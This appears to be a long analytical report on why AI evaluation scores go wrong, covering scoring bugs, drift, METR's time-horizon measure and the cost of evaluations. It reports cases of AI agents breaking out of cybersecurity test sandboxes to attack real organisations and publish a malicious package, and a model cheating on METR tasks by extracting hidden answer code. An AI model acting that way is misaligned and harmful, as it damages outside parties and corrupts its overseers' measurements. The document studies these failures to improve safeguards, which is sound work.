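The library had left wrongly marked pixels out of its IoU calculation. If an object covers 100 pixels and a model marks 400, including all 100 of the object's, the correct IoU is 0.25, but the library would have given a perfect 1. A user found the error by comparing the library's output with that of another implementation.

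Zhao and colleagues describe similar cases in lm-eval. The model Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test with one program for running models and 0.070 with another. Llama-3.1-8B got nearly perfect scores for summarising documents, an error that a user noticed by comparing them with published results. Both errors were large enough to look suspicious, but an error of two or three points probably wouldn't have been.

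The 8.3% figure doesn't measure how often scores are wrong, because a scoring error that nobody notices is never reported, whereas nearly everyone notices a crash. The figures also count a confusing instruction and a bug that spoils a whole leaderboard as one issue each. People who can't install a harness don't get far enough to find its scoring errors. A large share of the reports are also about the most popular harnesses.

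Developers can test scoring code without knowing the right score for any real model. They can check that the code follows rules any sensible measure must obey. For example, marking extra wrong pixels should lower a model's IoU, and a test of that rule would have exposed the library's bug. They can also run two independently written versions of the same measure and investigate any difference in the results.

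### Why scores drift, and what to do about it

Drift is a change in readings caused by the instrument or its surroundings rather than by the model under test. It's easy to mistake for progress or decline in the model.

Hosted models can change without the tester doing anything. A name such as "latest" may refer to a new model next month, and even a fixed version's responses can depend on the machines that run it. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each needing its own optimisations, and in 2025 it published an account of three infrastructure problems that had worsened Claude's responses. Testers can request a dated version and record when and through which provider they used it. If the model is open, they can save its files and run it themselves.

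A grader model can change in the same way. Suppose an older AI system's answers score 60% with the old grader and 64% with its replacement. If a newer system scores 70% with the new grader, it is six points ahead of the older system, not ten. Testers can work this out only if they have kept the older system's answers for the new grader to mark. Zhao and colleagues found that many harnesses leave users to set up the grader separately, which makes it easier to lose track of the grader's version.

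Datasets can disappear or change at their source. A collection of legal texts became unavailable to lm-eval users after a change at Hugging Face, although nobody had edited lm-eval's code. An edited answer key is harder to notice than a missing dataset, because the harness loads it as usual and reports different scores. Maintainers can guard against both problems by keeping a copy of the data along with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The harness recalculates the checksum before each run and stops if it has changed.

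New versions of software libraries can break a harness or change how it prepares text. To avoid this, developers can list the exact version of every library in a file or package the whole set-up as a container image. Only 12 of the 57 harnesses provide a container image. Pinned software eventually won't run the newest models, so developers will need to upgrade it. Before they do, they should run the old and new set-ups on the same tasks and record in a changelog which scores changed and why.

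A few frozen references can show where drift comes from. The testers keep a set of old answers with their grades, and the files of an open model that they run on their own machines. Every month they grade the old answers again, and run both the open model and the hosted model that interests them:

| Old answers, graded again | Open model, run again | Hosted model, run again | Likely source of the change |
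|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Different | The grader or scoring code |
| Same | Different | Different | The data, prompts or software |
| Same | Same | Different | The hosted model or its provider |

A result counts as different only if it differs by more than the usual noise. The method misses some faults. For example, a fault that affects only a new conversation format won't change the results of an old model that doesn't use that format.

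Stored answers also make some repairs easier, because testers can rescore the answers after fixing the grader, the scoring code or the answer key.

### The tests that reached the internet

A fault in a test environment can produce a wrong score or, much worse, let a model break into real systems. In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

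All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments from Irregular, the testing company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

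OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website in an Irregular test, again because the site shared a name with the fictional target. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that a spokesperson attributed an incident at Meta to the same fault. OpenAI distinguishes these cases from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave agents internet access but didn't explicitly tell them how they could use it. Cutting off internet access would have fixed Irregular's tests, but the Institute's test needed clearer instructions and tighter limits.

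Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. The Record quotes a critic who objects that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents one. If the fault was in one scenario, Irregular's customers need to check only the runs that used it for spoiled results, but if it was in a network setting that several scenarios shared, they need to check the runs from all of those scenarios.

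The open connection also spoiled the measurement. The exercises were meant to test whether a model could break into a particular simulated network, and a model that spends hours attacking someone else's website is doing a different task.

A fourth incident shows another way an environment can make a score invalid. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried and failed to leave the exercise eight times, then attacked a real machine. A harness that checks whether the target still works could end such a run and label it invalid. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and the target breaks in ten others, its success rate is 40% with the broken runs included and 44% without them. Excluding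 them is right if the environment failed by itself, but more debatable if the model broke the target, because avoiding that may be part of the skill being tested.

Anthropic's conclusions about its models' behaviour were also affected. In July, it said that Claude had attacked real systems because the model believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly retracts this explanation. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its own run one at a time, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, it had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

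The researchers also restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of trials, up from about 11%, but it was no less likely to go ahead. It gave up that route only when told explicitly that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of trials. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. The edited runs may not perfectly reproduce the original conditions, but they are better evidence than the model's own statements about what it believed.

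### How to check an environment

Anthropic lists several precautions that might have prevented the first three incidents, including a check of every route to the internet before the tests began. In this negative control, a small program inside the environment tries to contact an outside address and must fail. The program should also be able to reach a machine inside the simulation, because a program that can't connect to anything would pass the first test.

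Testers need to run the program from each machine that the model could take over and with each password it could find. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, so a check from its starting point alone might have found nothing wrong.

Testing the connection is far more efficient than waiting for a model to misuse it. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even at one in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an incident. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so a single well-placed check could have found it.

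Checking once whether a real company uses a fictional company's name isn't enough. Irregular did check, but missed a little-known website. Even if that site hadn't existed, someone could have registered the name a month later. Irregular now recommends that testers check the names again before each run.

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for such tests. The agencies recommend blocking all network traffic except to approved addresses, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that, after an incident, operators should preserve the environment as far as an investigation needs it and confirm that logging and network limits work before restarting any agents.

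### What a run record must hold

Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident. It covered only the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it relied on an AI agent's search to find them. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic came across another set of runs with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

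METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Given what happened at Anthropic, that result is only modestly reassuring.

The 481-million-transcript search would have been much easier if each run had come with a reliable record of its network access. A commentary in SC Media argues that every evaluation should leave a dated record of this kind, and that customers should have the right to ask which of their past runs used a faulty set-up. The contents of the record follow from the faults that might turn up later:

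| Fault discovered later | What the record needs | What testers can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code or grader was wrong | Versions of both, the grader's instructions, the model's full answers | Score the answers again |
| Answer key or data changed | Checksum of the data, a label for each item | Rescore or drop the affected items |
| Hosted model behaved differently | Model version, provider, settings, time of each request | Run the affected tests again |
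| Environment was open to the internet | Results of the connection checks, network logs, list of permitted targets | Look for harm, then discard or repeat the runs |
| Target stopped working | Results of regular checks on the target | Mark the runs as invalid |

The network entry in a run's record has to come from a test of the actual connection. An entry copied from the intended settings would have read "no internet access" for every run that went wrong. The record also has to list which safeguards were active, since companies often turn some off to measure what a model can do.

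Records have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and Anthropic found it more than six months later, so logs deleted after 90 days would have been no help. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by the co-founder of a security company, gives other delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months. It also advises keeping logs where the agent can't reach them. Storing logs for a long time is also risky, because transcripts of successful attacks can contain stolen passwords and working malicious code.

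### Who does the repairs

In his 2014 essay *Rethinking Repair*, the information scientist Steven Jackson argued that people who study technology pay too much attention to invention and too little to breakdown and repair. The people who keep things working get little credit, although they may understand a device in ways its designers don't.

Users found the errors in the image library and the summary scores by comparing the results with something else, though nobody had been assigned to do this. Successful repairs are easy to overlook because the scores then look normal. Researchers can expect citations for publishing a new benchmark, but for fixing an old one they may get a line in a changelog and complaints that last year's scores no longer match.

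Commercial testing adds time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, which leaves little time to check that the test environment is set up as everyone assumes. The tester and its customer may also each think the other has checked it. Irregular now plans to agree the details of each set-up with its customers in writing, and is forming a team whose job is to challenge the company's own assumptions.

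### When to repair and when to replace

Repair makes sense when the fault is in particular items, the grader or the software, and the test still measures what people want to know. Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, and the models ranked similarly on the corrected version. If testers have the old answers, they can often correct past scores too and continue the record of progress.

No software fix can help if developers have aimed their models at the test itself. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that every measure loses accuracy once people optimise for it. The usual response is to build a harder test, which the essay considers necessary but insufficient, because the new test will decay in the same way. It wants institutions to study why each test failed, and to watch for warning signs:

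- Scores rise abruptly to the maximum.
- The best systems become hard to tell apart.
- Scores improve but real-world results don't.
- Test questions turn up in training data.

The essay overstates how much models learn from an evaluation while it is running. Running a test doesn't normally change a model's weights. The pressure on the test comes from developers, who choose the training data and decide which version to release. The test is therefore less certain to decay than the essay claims, because developers who can't see its questions or scores have much less to optimize for.

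High scores alone don't show that a test has decayed, because the models may have mastered the subject. Testers can check by writing new questions of the same kind. If a model scores 92% on the old questions and 91% on the new ones, it has probably learned the subject. If it scores 70% on the new ones, either it has learned the old test or the new questions are harder. Testing an older model that finished training before the old questions appeared can help tell which, because it should score about the same on both sets if they are equally hard.

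The essay also proposes sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless somebody shows that it still works. This is a good rule for tests that regulators use, since at present a bad test can stay in use because nobody has the job of withdrawing it. But a fixed expiry date is a crude safeguard. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it, so an annual review could easily have come too late.

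A test that can no longer rank the best models may still be worth running. If every recent model scores 99% and a new release scores 90%, either the release or the harness has a fault, and the developers have good reason to find out which before they trust the release's other scores.

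## METR's time horizon: how one instrument was replaced and repaired

METR has repaired and replaced its best-known instrument, and has published enough detail for outsiders to follow the changes. The instrument measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long a human expert needs for them. METR found that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The chart of this trend became one of the most widely cited pictures of AI progress.

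### How the measure works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure as the 50% time horizon. METR first pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of its current tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

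AI agents then attempt each task several times, and code marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, both software and people look for attempts that may have exploited a loophole, and several reviewers decide how to score them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

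$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Each model has its own fitted values of *h* and *b*. The formula is simpler when written as the odds of success, which are (*h*/*t*)^*b*. On a task of length *h* the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. With *h* = 720 minutes and *b* = 0.8, the odds on a one-hour task are 12^0.8, or about 7.3 to 1, which is a success rate of 88%.

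A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is

$$h_{80}=h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}$$

For *h* = 720 minutes, this gives about 127 minutes if *b* is 0.8 and about 71 minutes if *b* is 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

Many tasks are similar to one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples the families, tasks and attempts many times and fits the curve again each time.

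The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take human experts, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also differ between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

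### New tasks and new software

By the end of 2025, METR was short of hard tasks. Only 14 of its 170 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring code had errors. With the new suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest.

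METR also moved from Vivaria, evaluation software that it had written itself, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three of them on the new tasks with both. The 50% horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
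|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, changing the software alone lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR compared each model's scores task by task and found significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better with Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed more than o3's, but the difference in its scores was not significant. A strong model's horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, so it can probably change a lot while the average score barely changes.

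METR also checked whether the move had broken individual tasks, and only three showed a significant difference between the two programs. Testing 170 tasks at the usual 5% level could produce about eight such differences by chance. On the new tasks, o3 did about equally well with both programs. METR concludes that the software explains a small share of the revision, and that the new tasks and random noise explain most of it.

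METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the other 19, some were no longer available. The oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others were so far behind the best models when they were released that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

### Why progress seemed to speed up

The revision also changed the measured speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the two trends use mostly the same models. Older models have lower horizons on the new suite and recent models have higher ones, which makes the trend line steeper.

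Two models are enough to show the effect. An early version of GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, went from 138 to 214. On the old figures, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's. That is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new figures it was 61 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. (METR's own trend uses all the leading models, so its numbers differ.)

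The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old values for the three earliest models, which makes this stability less reassuring. The new figure of 131 days lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the suite therefore now measures a slightly different quantity. Welty and colleagues treat a changed test as a new instrument, and by that standard Time Horizon 1.1 replaced the original. The difference between the old estimate of 165 days and the new one of 131 doesn't show that AI progress accelerated, because it comes from the change of instrument.

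### The penalty on the slope

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Alexander Barry explains it in a research note for METR. The software was supposed to choose the *h* and *b* that made the observed results most likely. Instead it had been maximising

$$C\sum w\,\big[S\ln p+(1-S)\ln(1-p)\big]-b^2$$

with *C* set to 10. Here *S* is the model's success rate on a task, *p* is the rate the curve predicts and *w* is the task's weight. The sum rewards a good fit. The last term penalises steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat.

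For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer 50% horizon. Suppose the results establish that a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks, but there are too few longer tasks to constrain the curve beyond that. With a slope of 0.8, the curve falls to 50% at 11.5 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.7, the curve reaches 50% at 13.4 hours, while the 80% horizon drops from 122 minutes to 111. Weak models fail most tasks, so a flatter curve tends to shorten their 50% horizon.

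Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The wrong values had looked plausible, and the confidence intervals could not have exposed the error because METR had computed them with the same penalty. METR had kept the results of the attempts, so it could correct the error by refitting the curves, without rerunning any models.

### Other defensible analyses

Barry then tried other reasonable choices, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time. He found that several of them would have changed its horizon by more than the mistake had:

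| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Adjusted for noise, public tasks left out | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks shortened the 50% horizon, though a measure of ability shouldn't fall when a model does better. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model sometimes fails them, the fitted curve has to be flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures the curve can be steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limits of the suite.

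About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from the suite's five research engineering tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry notes that Opus 4.6 does especially well on this kind of task in general. He suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

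The human times are a less obvious source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. To estimate the effect, he added noise to the times, measured how the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. On average, adding as much noise as the data already contain multiplied the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 1.57, so he divided by 1.57 to correct for the existing noise. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because the added noise made no difference in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

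Other reasonable curves also lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by as much as 100%. When Barry tested the curves on task families he had left out of the fitting, the curves that gave every model the same slope predicted best.

Barry's results generally fall within METR's confidence intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

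Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption, still present with Barry's different slopes, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and replaced ln *t* in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

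Their method predicted left-out results better than the shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results.

### Where the scale runs out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the January suite as nearly saturated. No task in it is longer than 30 hours. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and the best models were failing very few. As a result, the newest points on the chart were the least certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that nobody could tell whether the acceleration those points suggested was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are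 unreliable with its current tasks.

The following month, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends on what happens to those attempts:

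| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The standard rule may be too harsh, as it would have been for the fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved in SWE-bench Pro. But discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining tasks effectively set no upper limit.

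METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This judgement is sensible, but it relies on the trend that the instrument was built to measure. Closing the loopholes would help here too. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

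### Objections to the measure

Some critics reject human time as a measure of task difficulty. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but considers this measure a mistake. Barry partly agrees, calling human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks overall, but much less well in other areas, including METR's own experiment with questions about videos.

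Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the measure, adds in a note for METR that horizons differ between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. A horizon therefore describes performance on a particular collection of tasks, and people misuse it when they quote it as the length of job that AI can do in general.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, but says consistency matters most. He is largely right about the trend, because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

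An error that affects only the long tasks would change the trend slightly. Suppose an early model's horizon of 4 minutes is right but a recent model's 12 hours should be 6. The number of doublings between them falls from 7.5 to 6.5, so the doubling time is about 15% longer. The same error would have a larger effect on a trend measured over a short period, such as the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with this point.

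*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times could distort the results. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Taking those attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction for noise lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easier ones and could also change the doubling time.

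Witkin's complaint about realism has better support, and METR concedes much of it. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Kwa adds that AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that software can grade, so a test made of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' abilities.

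Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the chart with what happens inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. METR's corrected results put Opus 4.6, released in February, at 50% on 12-hour tasks. Part of this gap may come from how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to the task, as a newly hired contractor would be, and an OpenAI researcher who knows the code might do the same job in a fraction of the time. The rest of the gap probably reflects how much harder real work is, so Naam's main point stands.

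The suite also can't measure a 99% time horizon, which limits its use for people who need an agent to be that reliable. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Kwa never meant people to rely on the figure for a particular model. In January he wrote that he didn't know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He stands by the long-run trend, and the reanalyses mostly support it.

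### Longer tasks and questions of judgement

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

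Open-ended tasks partly address the complaint about realism, but they bring back the problem of how to grade them. The usefulness of an evaluation is a matter of opinion, so METR's researchers could disagree about it with each other or with outsiders.

Longer tasks raise a different problem, which Nguyen and Fithian described a month before the update. Over most of the range up to 30 hours, tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI, but this may not continue beyond that range. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, a modest improvement in the models will raise horizons sharply, as happened between 2 and 30 minutes. Unlike a straight-line fit, a plot of each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans would reveal this, provided that the models pass some of the long tasks and fail others.

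## What limited compute and access do to measurement

Longer tasks are also more expensive to evaluate. An agent may use millions of tokens on a 100-hour task, and timing one person on it means paying for two and a half weeks of work. Evaluators can make only the measurements they can afford, on models they have permission to examine.

### What an evaluation costs

The cost of running one agent through a test is roughly

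$$\text{cost}=N\times K\times T\times c$$

where *N* is the number of tasks, *K* the attempts per task, *T* the average number of tokens per attempt and *c* the average price of a token. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That is $1.84 per attempt. Their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt.

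Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for a single pass through SWE-bench Verified, and over $2,200 for SWE-bench Multimodal with the most expensive of three models. Attempting each Multimodal task ten times would raise that cost to over $22,000 for one version of one agent.

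Precision is expensive too. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many independent tasks, and so about four times the money.

Human baselines can cost far more than running the agents. Suppose a test has 100 tasks of eight hours each, and three people attempt each task for $100 an hour. Timing the people costs $240,000, while running an agent five times on each task at $10 per attempt costs $5,000. Testers can reuse the human times for every later model, but they have to time people again when they add new tasks. The expense may be partly why METR has timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks.

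Published costs also need checking. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that inconsistent accounting can distort comparisons between agents, and uses one standard method to recalculate the costs of 58,197 task records from the leaderboard.

### The budget is part of the result

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* shows how much a score can depend on spending. The benchmark has 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which software can check proofs. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

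The $300 has to pay for both finding the proof and writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

Astra's run also had a pricing error. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices instead. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so the attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less. This excluded a third solution, which had cost $405.

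The correction isn't perfect, because the agent could see its remaining budget. When it had really spent $300, the display showed about $140 left, and the agent might have worked differently with the right figure. The error still produced useful data, because the three solutions cost $218, $247 and $405. The same attempts would have scored zero with a $200 limit and three with a $500 limit.

Epoch then tried the same problems again with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Counting every attempt, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems:

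| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Much of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at 56 of the problems that Astra never solved.

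Success depends on luck as well as budget. Only two of the six solutions to problem 74 cost less than $100, so a single attempt capped at $100 would probably have failed. Repeated attempts are particularly useful in Lean because software can identify the correct proof. Solving a problem once in five attempts would be much less useful if nobody could tell which answer was right.

Astra's score of two is better for comparing models, because all five models had the same limits. Its score of five is better evidence of what it can do with more money, but comparing that score with the other models' zeros would be unfair, because Epoch made the extra attempts only with Astra. Those zeros are also weak evidence that the other models can't solve such problems. If the problems were a random sample from a larger pool, solving none of 68 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

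A limit in dollars also makes the score depend on prices. If OpenAI halved Astra's price, the $405 solution would fit within the limit, and the score would rise to three without any change in the model. Testers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the score at several budgets, along with the number of tokens used. Which budget matters most depends on the question. Someone asking whether a criminal group could use a model for an attack should consider how much the group could spend.

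The test will be hard to repeat with later models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch can compare models on the other 51 problems, but nobody has solved any of those, so every model tested so far would score zero.

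### Choosing a smaller test

A staged monitor saves compute by sending only some cases to an expensive model, and testers can save it by running only some of the items. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a way to choose them. A common version gives each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability *θ*:

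$$P(\text{correct}\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

METR's curve has a similar form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

Testers first estimate *a* and *b* for each item from the answers of models they have already tested. They can then calculate how much an item reveals about a model of ability *θ*, a quantity called its information:

$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P),\qquad SE(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum I(\theta)}}$$

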